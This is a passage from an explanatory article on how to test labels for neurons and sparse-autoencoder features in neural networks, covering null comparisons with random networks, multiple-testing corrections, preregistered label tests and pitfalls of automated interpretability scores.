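| 100 neurons in Llama (Choi and colleagues) | Average correlation of 0.61 when a model trained for the task predicts activations | Average correlation of 0.38 when an ordinary model predicts them from the same labels |

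The figures of 66% and 0.6% for the share of highly selective units in the same layer are both correct, but a reader who saw only the first would form the opposite view of the layer from a reader who saw only the second.

The studies mostly use one of two standards. Elhage and colleagues asked whether a unit appears to have a theme at a glance, and Bills and colleagues asked whether a label predicts the unit's activations. Neither standard requires showing that no other label does equally well, a stricter test that the studies rarely meet.

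Unit 1,407, the invented SAE feature from the newspaper example, shows how much these standards differ. "Punishment" fits 90% of its exemplars, so the label would pass the 80% rule at a glance. It would probably also predict activations fairly well on more newspaper text. But if the rival label about lengths of time is right, it would predict activations on cookery blogs better than "punishment" would.

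Similarly, a label that is too broad can still get a high correlation. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for labelling SAE features, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A model that used the label "the word 'stop'" would still predict every real activation and could get a high correlation.

Choi and colleagues came closest to the strictest standard, because each label they chose had outscored 24 others. Of the five candidates they show for one neuron, a label about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, one about specific capital letters scored 0.28, and the others scored below 0.1. Comparing candidates clearly helped, but the same labelling model generated them all from top-activating exemplars, so the right label might not have been among them.

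Studies also differ in what they count as a theme. Gale and colleagues asked people whether pictures generated to activate each unit had an object, animal or place in common. They trained participants to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture. Fewer than 5% of units met this standard in either of the two hidden layers tested. A perfect curve detector would have failed, but Elhage and colleagues' raters could have passed an equally abstract neuron in a language model.

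The generated pictures probably lowered the share too, because Zimmermann and colleagues found that such pictures helped people less than real photographs did in every network they tested. Gale and colleagues' 4% and Elhage and colleagues' 35% therefore don't show that language models have more interpretable neurons than image networks.

### What the other units may be

Some units without a clear label are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as a cat's paw and the front of a car. Elhage and colleagues can't rule out some deep similarity between the two, but they think it more likely that the network has put unrelated things together in one unit.

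Training can reward this even when the network has enough room. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example in which a model has one neuron that is either on or off. Four cues, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each is followed by a different word that the model has to predict. The model's loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word.

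If the neuron responds only to A, the model always predicts correctly after A but has to guess among three words otherwise. Its loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always narrows the choice to two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The shared neuron is harder to label but lets the model predict better. In real training runs, Bricken and colleagues forced models to have very few active neurons at a time, sometimes only one, and still did not get neurons with clean meanings.

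A single label for a neuron with several meanings tends to become vague. *NeuronScope* (2026) proposes giving each neuron several labels instead. One language model generates broad explanations from the exemplars, others split these into parts and group the parts into separate themes, and another refines each description by checking it against activations. This suits neurons that really have several meanings, but extra labels make a chance fit more likely, so each label needs its own test on new inputs.

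Other units are active too rarely to judge. A search through a million snippets might find one exemplar or none for each of the 292 rarely active features in Bricken and colleagues' SAE. When a unit is active almost everywhere, its top exemplars are a tiny part of what it responds to, and a label that covered the rest would have to describe most of the dataset. That may be why the high-frequency features in the Boltz-1 study were so hard to interpret.

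Finally, a unit may follow a consistent pattern that raters don't recognise. Bricken and colleagues were puzzled to find three features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and symbols. One turned out to respond to single digits within base64 text, which helps the model predict the next token because of how the tokeniser splits such text. Someone who knew base64 but not the tokeniser could easily give all three features the same label and see no reason for the difference between them.

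### A bad unit or a baffled rater

A rater may find no theme because the method picked out the wrong piece of the network, such as a single neuron when the concept is spread over many. The rater may also have missed a real meaning for lack of time, knowledge or imagination.

The strongest evidence that the choice of unit matters comes from Bricken and colleagues. One rater examined both neurons and features from the same layer. He found no hypothesis for the median neuron but was confident about his interpretation of the median feature. If the only problem had been that the layer's concepts were too strange for him, he should have struggled with the features too.

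Gale and colleagues also checked their raters on 995 units from AlexNet's output layer, where each unit's meaning is known because training assigned it a class. At least 80% of raters saw a common object for only 59% of those units, and no rater saw one for the "toy store" unit. By that standard, this combination of raters and pictures missed about four in ten units that had a correct label.

If raters missed interpretable hidden units at the same rate, the share in the earlier of the two hidden layers would rise only from 4.3% to about 7%. The miss rate could well be higher there, since hidden units may respond to things that have no everyday name, but it would have to be extremely high for most hidden units to detect ordinary objects.

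Results from automated labelling also suggest that the labeller caused some of the failures, since better labelling raised the scores of the same neurons. In OpenAI's work on GPT-2 XL, the average score rose when a more capable model wrote the labels, and again when GPT-4 revised them after looking for counterexamples. In the Transluce study, scores kept rising as the number of candidate labels grew, though by smaller amounts each time. Picking the best of many labels can raise a score by luck alone, but when Choi and colleagues rescored the chosen labels for 100 neurons on new passages, the scores fell by only 0.04 on average.

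Elhage and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for their 64-layer model but could not decide which applied. Larger models may have neurons for more sophisticated concepts, which nobody could identify in a minute or two, or the new design may work less well at that size. To help separate these possibilities, fresh raters could spend twenty minutes on each neuron in a random sample from both 64-layer models, including neurons that passed the first time, and then test their labels on new text. If the new design produces meaningful neurons that are hard to interpret, its lead over the standard design should grow with the extra time.

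## Comparing with inputs, directions and networks that should mean nothing

If blind raters find a theme in 60 of 100 randomly drawn features, readers can't judge that result without knowing how often the same raters would report a theme where none exists. Three kinds of null comparison are common, and each can rule out a different explanation for a good result.

| Null comparison | What it keeps from the real procedure | Explanation it can rule out |
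|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | The raters, the dataset and the length of the lists | The raters would see a theme in almost anything |
| Random directions | All of that, plus the network and the choice of inputs by activation | Any direction in the layer would give lists that look as good |
| Random weights | The raters, the dataset, the network's architecture and the labelling method | The themes come from the text or the architecture, and training added nothing |

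Random inputs test the reader, random directions test whether the unit is special, and random weights test whether training matters.

The right comparison depends on the claim. If the researcher with the newspaper SAE claims only that her features' exemplars have more in common than they would by chance, lists of random snippets are enough. If she claims that the SAE found better directions than random ones, she also needs exemplars for random directions. If she claims that the features show what the language model has learned, she has to train a second SAE on a copy of the model with random weights and evaluate its features the same way.

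### Subtracting what the null explains

Suppose that a share t of units have a real theme and that raters always recognise it. Among the other units, they see a false theme at the null rate n, which the researcher measures with null items. The observed rate is then o = t + (1 − t)n, and solving for t gives

t = (o − n) / (1 − n).

Cohen's kappa has the same form, with agreement between raters in place of themes.

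In Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT study, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists and 14% of the lists of random sentences. Correcting for the patterns found in random lists gives (0.80 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14), or about 77%. With only 25 neurons in the sample, the true share could easily be 55% or 90%, but the annotators clearly weren't imagining most of the patterns they saw.

The null rate for random directions is 82%, which gives about −10% in the formula. A share can't be negative, so the best estimate is zero. The same annotations therefore support the conclusion that the neurons' lists have real themes, but that those themes are not due to the neurons.

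The correction assumes that raters miss no real theme. If they recognised only 90% of real themes, the denominator would be 0.90 − n, and the corrected share against random sentences would rise from 77% to 87%. The correction also assumes that a unit with no meaning produces lists like the null ones. Random sentences don't meet this assumption in BERT, because the top sentences for any direction tend to resemble each other. The 77% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of lists that have a theme, but not of the share of neurons that have a meaning.

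The correction helps by making the result depend less on how strict the raters were. If a pattern counts when either annotator found one, the rate rises to 88% for neurons and 52% for random sentences, but the corrected share is still about 75%. Under the same rule, however, all 33 random directions had a pattern. With a null rate of 100%, the formula divides by zero and rightly has no answer, because a standard that every null item passes can't show that anything is special.

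### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

The most thorough comparison with random weights is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Thomas Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared five versions:

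- the ordinary trained model;
- a model whose weights they had replaced with random numbers from a bell curve, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, except that they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the model's input and output;
- the model as it was just before training began, which Pythia's developers had saved;
- a control with the trained weights, in which they replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

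In the control, the word "dog" has a different vector each time it appears, so nothing in the activations can consistently correspond to it. Heap and colleagues expected automated labelling to do no better than chance on this control.

They trained SAEs on the activations that pass from one layer to the next, sampling every fourth layer in the largest model. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They drew 100 random features from each SAE and used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write a label for each feature. In a test called "fuzzing", the same model was then given passages with some tokens marked and had to judge, from the label alone, whether the feature was active on the marked tokens.

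They scored the answers by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. A second test, in which the language model had to pick out the passages that contained active tokens, gave similar results, as did measures of how accurately the SAEs reconstructed the activations.

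An untrained network given ordinary text scored about as well as a trained one, while the control, a trained network given meaningless input, scored near chance. The label score seems to depend much more on whether the input has consistent structure than on whether the network has learned anything.

Heap and colleagues tested several more mundane explanations. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made little difference, and neither did changing the number of features within a wide range. They also trained deliberately poor SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many features as dimensions and four features active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed activations clearly worse than the standard ones, but their labels scored about as well.

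### The difference that the scores missed

Many SAE features respond to a single token, and such features are easy to label. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They took the exemplars used for labelling, added up the activation on each distinct token, and calculated the share pᵢ that fell on token i. The entropy of these shares is

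H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to "jail", "prison", "fine" and "ban" has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39.

Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but it stayed low in the random models. Their higher-entropy features were also harder to label, whereas the trained model had some features with both high entropy and high label scores. These features respond to many different tokens for a reason that someone can put into words, and they are the study's best evidence that training matters.

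A feature needs both high entropy and a label that scores well before it looks like something the network has learned. The control's features had consistently high entropy because they responded to a jumble of tokens, but their labels scored badly.

The paper prints a few randomly chosen features from the largest model, which show the difference clearly. For each of the nine features from the random versions, the top three exemplars share a single token. One feature responds to "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. Another responds to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". In the trained version, a feature from layer 8 responds to economic development and the authorities that promote it. However, a feature near the trained network's input responds to the word "Security", much like the features from the random networks.

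Some of the labels are also poor. The label for the "Stark" feature describes people or entities that possess things or have authority over them. The label for the "lat" feature describes nouns and adjectives in various contexts, which would fit almost any text. A person who saw either feature's exemplars would probably notice the shared token within seconds.

Bricken and colleagues had already tried a random network in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. This SAE also had many single-token features, such as one for "span" and one for "nature". Its other features responded to arbitrary-looking parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the text alone contains. According to Heap and colleagues,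 automated scores in that study separated the trained network from the random one well, which fits their own finding that the gap is widest in small models.

The two studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Both found single-token features in random networks and more complex ones in trained networks. An average label score gives full credit for the simple features, so it can hide this difference, which is obvious to someone who reads the lists.

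### Are a random network's features false?

The "Stark" feature does respond to "Stark", so it would be correct to label it that way. The network didn't need any training for this, because even a random network gives each token its own fixed vector, and later layers can scramble that vector without erasing it.

Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of this argument. Suppose each activation vector x is a sum of a few features, so that x ≈ Dz, where z lists each feature's strength and is mostly zeros, and D gives each feature's direction. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx ≈ WDz, which changes the features' directions but leaves z the same. An SAE that could find the features before the multiplication therefore has a good chance of finding them afterwards.

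Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks on invented data with 512 features packed into 256 dimensions. As expected, SAEs could describe this data with far fewer active features than they needed for random noise. But after both had passed through a random network, the difference was much smaller, because the noise had become easier to describe sparsely. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

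If a researcher's features do no better than a random network's, she no longer has evidence that they reflect learning. They may still describe the text accurately, and the trained network may use them. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Results for language may not carry over to other data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, where SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because rare tokens often correspond to concepts, so a network has many sparse, meaningful features without having to learn them. A chess concept such as a fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, does not correspond to any one symbol in the record of a game.

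### The salmon and the thousand units

Interpretability researchers began using random networks fairly recently, but neuroscience already has a famous null comparison. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then looked for voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume) whose signal changed when a photograph was shown.

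Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. With 8,064 tests at that threshold, about eight voxels should pass by chance. False positives tend to form clusters because neighbouring voxels have similar signals. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed.

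Scientists knew about this problem and often ignored it. In a later journal version under the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging papers from 2008 had used a correction. They found 193 of 260 (74%) in the journal *NeuroImage* and 9 of 42 (21%) at one conference poster session.

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 neurons for a link with some concept, and none has one. At a threshold of p < 0.05, about 50 will pass by chance. The lowest p-value will typically be around 0.001, which would look convincing if she reported only that neuron.

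She can correct for this in two main ways. One is the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, as it would for candidate circuits. Each unit then has to reach p < 0.00005. The correction is valid even when the units are correlated, but it can then be stricter than necessary and miss real effects.

The other is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. In the usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, she sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 × k/1,000. The k units with the smallest p-values pass. For example, if 60 units have p-values of 0.003 or less, all 60 pass, because 0.05 × 60/1,000 is 0.003. Chance alone would put about three of 1,000 units at or below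 0.003, or 5% of the 60 that pass.

Limiting the false discovery rate suits a researcher who wants a list of promising units to investigate, but she needs the stricter correction if she plans to base a paper on a single unit.

Neither method corrects the inflated scores that come from selecting the best units, which Bennett and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

### Finding sentiment in a random BERT

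*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson of the dead salmon study to neural networks. Its opening demonstration runs 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers averaged each layer's activations over each sentence and broke them down into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then tested whether each component in each layer was correlated with how positive the review was. Several correlations reached p < 0.05, even though the network had learned nothing about language.

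The researchers deliberately left out any correction, and they expect one would remove these correlations. Their other result is harder to dismiss. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input, to predict the sentiment of a review, and it did better than chance on sentences it had not seen. The random network had kept enough information about which words were in each sentence for the probe to learn that some words go with bad reviews.

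A probe's accuracy should therefore be compared with its accuracy on random networks, and not just with guessing. The paper gives a test that works for any score. The researcher applies her method to B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.0099.

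The paper reports three such tests with 100 random networks each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is available from the tokens themselves and is preserved even by a random network.

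In the third test, researchers gave place names to a small Pythia model and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. When the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything after them, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than that, so its layers did add something. But someone who compared the trained model only with guessing would have credited its layers with information about location that was largely present in the embeddings.

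These examples involve different kinds of error, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four. Each can also affect the label of a single unit, such as the invented unit 1,407:

- Estimation error is variation due to the sample, the random seed or uncorrected testing. Another million newspaper snippets might give a noticeably different list of exemplars.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If the unit responds to four unrelated things, no label of three words will describe it well.
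- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as "punishment" and "a length of time after 'for'" nearly do on newspaper text.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when, for example, the researcher measures which inputs activate the unit and then writes about what the unit makes the model do.

The sentiment demonstration uses uncorrected testing. It also has a mismatch, because predicting sentiment from activations doesn't show that the network computes it. Statistical corrections deal with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks catch many mismatches. Neither helps much with non-identifiability, which the paper presents as the deepest problem.

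Its example is a tiny network in which two nodes both copy the input, and the output is on if either node is on. One person could explain the network's behaviour by the first node alone and another by the second alone, and both explanations would predict every output and beat any random network. To find out that the network uses both nodes, someone has to switch on one node by hand and see what happens.

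A researcher can also randomise a single block of the network instead of all of it, use a partly trained copy, or rotate a layer's activations at random. Rotation keeps all the information in the layer but turns each neuron into a random direction, so it tests whether individual neurons matter. Several of these take no more computation than running the network once.

### Working out the null for a single neuron

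Testing many units against random networks soon requires a lot of computation. To reach the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005 for 1,000 units, the formula above would need 19,999 random networks. One alternative is to record only the best score of any unit in each random network and compare the real network's best score with those. The null then includes the search for the best unit, and 100 random networks are enough. Another is to derive the distribution of scores expected by chance mathematically.

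Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, did this for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept, such as one's grandmother. They gave TabPFN records from a hospital emergency department and looked for neurons that tracked a category of diagnosis. The model has 12 layers of 192 neurons each, or 2,304 in all.

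For each diagnosis, they ranked the neurons by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has that diagnosis. A neuron's "surprisal" for the diagnosis is −ln q, where q is the share of neurons that rank at least as high as it does. With 2,304 neurons, the top-ranked one always gets ln 2,304, or 7.74. A neuron's selectivity for a diagnosis is its surprisal for that diagnosis divided by the sum of its surprisals for all diagnoses.

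Under the null hypothesis, neurons have no preference for any diagnosis, so each neuron's ranks are random. Its surprisals then behave like the pieces of a stick broken at random points. With C diagnoses there are C pieces and C − 1 breaks. A given piece takes up at least a share s of the stick only if every break misses that stretch, which has probability

(1 − s)^(C − 1).

With 20 diagnoses, the probability of a selectivity of at least 0.5 for one particular diagnosis by chance is 0.5¹⁹, or about one in 524,000. But Knauer and Rodner test two measures for each of the 2,304 × 20 pairs of neurons and diagnoses, which makes 92,160 tests. Multiplying the probability by this number gives a corrected p-value of about 0.18, so a neuron with half its surprisal on one of the 20 diagnoses could easily turn up by chance in a search this large.

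They applied this to four prediction tasks and reported the pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity in each:

| What the model predicted | Diagnosis linked to the neuron | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
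| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or transfer to intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The neuron in the last row is more informative about transport accidents than any of the other 2,303, yet its corrected p-value is 1. Some neuron has to rank first for every diagnosis, so ranking first is not evidence of anything. Surprisal can never be significant under this correction, because the smallest possible p-value for a rank is 1/2,304, and multiplying it by the number of tests always gives more than 1. As Knauer and Rodner acknowledge, the result effectively depends on selectivity alone.

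The two significant results depend on assumptions that probably don't hold exactly. The derivation treats a neuron's surprisals for different diagnoses as independent, but diagnoses often occur together, and a neuron that tracks how ill someone is will be informative about many of them. It also treats neurons as independent, although neurons in the same network share inputs. A very small p-value is especially sensitive to such errors because it comes from the far tail of the distribution. A check that needs fewer assumptions would be to shuffle the diagnoses among patients, keeping each patient's set together, and repeat the whole search a few hundred times.

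Even a trustworthy p-value only rejects the hypothesis that the neuron and the diagnosis are unrelated. For the neuron linked to transport accidents, Knauer and Rodner list the three inputs most informative about its activation: recent hospital stays, oxygen level and the urgency score given on arrival. They suggest that the neuron may encode signs of a chest injury from a crash. Low oxygen and high urgency would fit that, but recent hospital stays would fit a patient with chronic lung disease at least as well.

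## Fixing the label and its predictions before the test

A null comparison can show that a unit responds to something, but not which label is right. Knauer and Rodner's neuron might track either chronic lung disease or chest injuries from crashes, and both labels fit the inputs they listed. To choose between them, a researcher has to first work out where the two labels disagree, then look at new patients. If she sees the patients first, she can usually interpret them to suit the label she already has.

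Preregistration means making a dated record of hypotheses, tests and analysis choices before seeing the test data. For a single unit, this can be a one-page record of the label, at least one rival label, what each predicts, and which results would count as failure. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also starts from the idea that a feature's description is a hypothesis about how the feature behaves.

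### Why a label needs inputs that didn't suggest it

Suppose a researcher takes twenty newspaper snippets at random and writes a label that covers them all, such as "sheep, planning disputes, or events on a Tuesday". The label would fit far fewer of the next twenty. Its perfect score on the first twenty shows only that she summarised the list well, and she could get the same score for any list, whether or not the snippets were chosen because they activate a particular unit.

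Scoring a label on the exemplars used to write it is circular, so Oikarinen and colleagues require separate datasets for writing labels and evaluating them. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) uses 70% of the images to write the labels, 10% to tune the method and 20% to compute the final score.

The two sets can also overlap by accident. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports an overlap between training and test examples in delphi, a tool for labelling features automatically. Newspapers carry a similar risk because many local papers print the same agency story. If the researcher splits her snippets at random, copies of one story can end up in both sets, so splitting by story or by date is safer.

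### Two ways for a label to be wrong

In another invented example, a unit's top 20 exemplars are all about chess, so the researcher labels it "chess". She then checks every token in a new collection of a million:

| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About chess | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Not about chess | 8,500 | 989,500 | 998,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

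The unit is active in 1,500 of the 2,000 cases where the text is about chess (75%), but these make up only 15% of the 10,000 cases where it is active.

These percentages measure different errors. A label is too broad if many inputs that fit it leave the unit inactive, and too narrow if many of the unit's activations are on inputs that don't fit it. The label "chess" is a little too broad and much too narrow. The unit might respond to competitions in general but most strongly to chess, which the top 20 exemplars didn't show.

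It is best to say in words what each percentage measures, because the technical names are easy to confuse. Oikarinen and colleagues call the 15% "recall" and the 75% "precision", but someone who thought of the unit as a chess detector would swap the two names.

Some scores hide the problem when used alone. The label "chess" correctly predicts whether the unit is active on 99.1% of tokens, but a label that matched no tokens would be right on 99.0%. The correlation between the label and the unit's activity, about 0.33, is more informative.

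Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such scores by taking a correct label and making it either too narrow or too broad. To narrow it, they randomly removed half of the inputs that counted as fitting. To broaden it, they randomly added enough inputs to roughly double that number. A good score should fall in both cases. Five scores passed both tests: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap measure from the earlier pet example, and two that combine precision and recall (F1 and AUPRC).

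An alternative is to divide the concept's frequency among the unit's activations by its overall frequency, but this ratio can mislead. For chess it is 15% to 0.2%, or 75. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found a flaw in a ratio of this kind. Suppose a word occurs m times among N tokens, and a feature is active on f tokens that include all m. The ratio is (m/f) / (m/N) = N/f, which does not depend on m. A feature active on ten of a million tokens would score 100,000 whether the word occurred once or ten times. Ranking features by this ratio can therefore favour those that are rarely active over those with good labels.

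### From a vague claim to one that can fail

A label also has to make predictions specific enough that they could turn out wrong. Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a hypothesis this specific by improving one in four steps. Their example is about neurons that respond selectively to some feature, but the same steps work for the label of unit 1,407, the invented SAE feature from the newspaper example.

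| Strength | Leavitt and Morcos's hypothesis | A similar claim about unit 1,407 |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. | The unit is about punishment. |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist. | Some inputs that activate the unit mention punishment. |
| Average | If selectivity is needed for the best accuracy, deleting selective neurons should lower accuracy. | New sentences about punishment should activate the unit more than other sentences do. |
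| Strong | Deleting neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If networks rely more on combinations of neurons, deleting those should do more damage. | The unit should be active on "fined £200" and inactive on "simmer for forty minutes". If it tracks lengths of time, the opposite should happen. |

No result would clearly contradict the very weak version, because "foundation" and "about" are too vague. The weak version could fail, but it gives no baseline, so even a chance match would count as confirmation. The average version includes an experiment and its expected result. The strong version adds a rival explanation and the result expected if that explanation is right.

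Leavitt and Morcos's stronger hypotheses are about what happens to a network when someone deletes part of it, but the hypotheses for unit 1,407 are only about which inputs activate the unit. A claim about how the unit affects what the model writes would need its own prediction and experiment.

### A protocol for one unit

The researcher can turn a strong hypothesis into a preregistered test in six steps:

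1. Split the inputs into a part for writing labels, a part for testing them and a reserve. Set aside a second, quite different dataset as well.
2. Write the label and at least one serious rival, using only the first part.
3. Record what each label predicts, especially for inputs on which they disagree.
4. Fix the number of test inputs, the activation that counts as "active", the pass mark in both directions, and the changes that are allowed after the test begins.
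5. Post the record somewhere that dates it and prevents later edits, then run the test.
6. Report the result for every registered label. Treat any revised label as a new hypothesis that needs new data.

For unit 1,407, she puts 60% of the newspaper stories in the first part and 20% in each of the others, and she sets aside a collection of cookery blogs. She records three labels. They agree that the unit should be active on "jailed for six years" and inactive on "opened a new library", so those sentences can't help her choose. Two other kinds of sentence can:

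| Test sentence | "Punishment" | "A length of time after 'for'" | "The length of a punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fined £200" | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| "simmer for forty minutes" | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

The third label is worth including because it covers the case where neither kind of sentence activates the unit. If she left it out, she would probably think of it after seeing that result and present it as a conclusion from the data.

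*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that the right test depends on the kind of label. A feature for a grammatical pattern should still respond to that pattern when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for a particular word needn't respond to synonyms. "A six-year sentence" is therefore another useful test. It states the length of a punishment without the word "for", so only the label about lengths of time after "for" predicts that the unit will be inactive.

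She decides to test 100 sentences of each kind. For a label to pass, the unit must be active on at least 70 of the 100 sentences in every group where the label predicts activity, and on no more than 10 in any group where it predicts none. The label must also fit at least half of a random sample of the unit's activations. A unit that is active on 60% of such sentences in the long run would reach the 70% threshold only about 2% of the time with 100 sentences, but about 25% of the time with 20.

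Suppose the unit is active on 6 of the 100 sentences about fines and 61 of the 100 about cooking times. "Punishment" and "the length of a punishment" both fail badly. "A length of time after 'for'" comes closest but misses the pass mark by nine sentences.

She notices that many of the failures give a vague length, such as "for ages". She could change the label to "a numbered length of time after 'for'", which would score higher on these sentences and might well be correct. But if she split the sentences in half in twenty irrelevant ways and kept the highest-scoring half, her score would typically rise by chance from 61% to about 71%, just above the pass mark. She should therefore report that all three registered labels failed, and test the new one on the reserve.

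The changes she allows in advance should not depend on which label they help. She can remove duplicate sentences and sentences that the software cut off halfway. Excluding "unnatural" sentences is risky unless she defines the word beforehand.

Using different words for labels at different stages also helps. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which studies a network for particle physics data, does this well. It calls a feature a "candidate" when it is associated with a concept in one part of the data, "validated" when it passes tests on another part, and "causal" only if it also passes tests that intervene on the network. In these terms, "a numbered length of time after 'for'" is still a candidate.

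A dated record is less reliable here than in a study of people, because the researcher could have run the network on the test stories before posting the record without anyone knowing. She can rule this out by using stories that newspapers publish the following week.

### Automated scores as tests of a label

Much automated labelling already follows part of this protocol by writing a label in one step and testing it in another. In Bills and colleagues' work on GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 wrote each label from the five text excerpts that most activated the neuron. In their test, called simulation, a language model used the label to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the real activations.

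In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) use tests that take less compute and require predicting only whether a feature is active. In "detection", a language model reads the label and a whole passage, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. The paper also introduced "fuzzing", the test with marked tokens that Heap and colleagues used on random networks. A label that names the right words but not the right contexts can score well on fuzzing and less well on detection, so a gap between the two scores can suggest that the label gets the context wrong.

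The choice of test inputs can matter more than the choice of test. Suppose a scorer can tell perfectly whether a passage is about chess and uses that to predict when the invented chess unit is active:

| New inputs used in the test | Share that the label "chess" gets right |
|---|---|
| The 20 strongest activations and 20 random inactive tokens | About 100% |
| 20 activations drawn at random and 20 random inactive tokens | About 57% |
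| 40 random tokens | About 99% |

Only the middle row shows that most of the unit's activations have nothing to do with chess. All three tests would use new inputs, so separate test data is not enough if it comes from the top of the range. Simulation scores often mix the strongest activations with random inputs, as in the first row. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation no longer reliably detected overly broad labels when they sampled inputs this way, although it otherwise passed both of their checks.

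None of these tests is likely to reveal that the label is also slightly too broad. Only about one in 2,000 inactive tokens is about chess, so a random sample of 20 will rarely include one. The researcher has to look for text about chess and see how often the unit stays inactive on it.

A scorer can also do well without using the label. For example, if a tool cuts every exemplar so that the active token falls in the middle, a scorer that guesses the middle token will often be right. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* studies such shortcuts in evaluation data. A simple check is to shuffle the labels among units and see how far the scores fall.

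Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models to write and to test labels. A single model doing both could make the same mistake about a concept both times, or use wording that only it can interpret, and still get a high score. Even with separate models, a good score doesn't show that training created the feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values and got scores comparable to those of ordinary SAEs.

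### How bias gets back in

Many tools write several labels for each unit and keep the one that scores best. Suppose a tool tests 25 labels on 40 inputs each, and every label would be right on 60% of inputs in the long run. If the labels' errors are independent, the best label will score about 75% on average, but it will score only about 60% on new inputs. The tool therefore needs one set of inputs for choosing the label and another for the score it reports. Choi and colleagues did this for a sample of 100 neurons and found only a small drop, but the drop may be larger for other tools.

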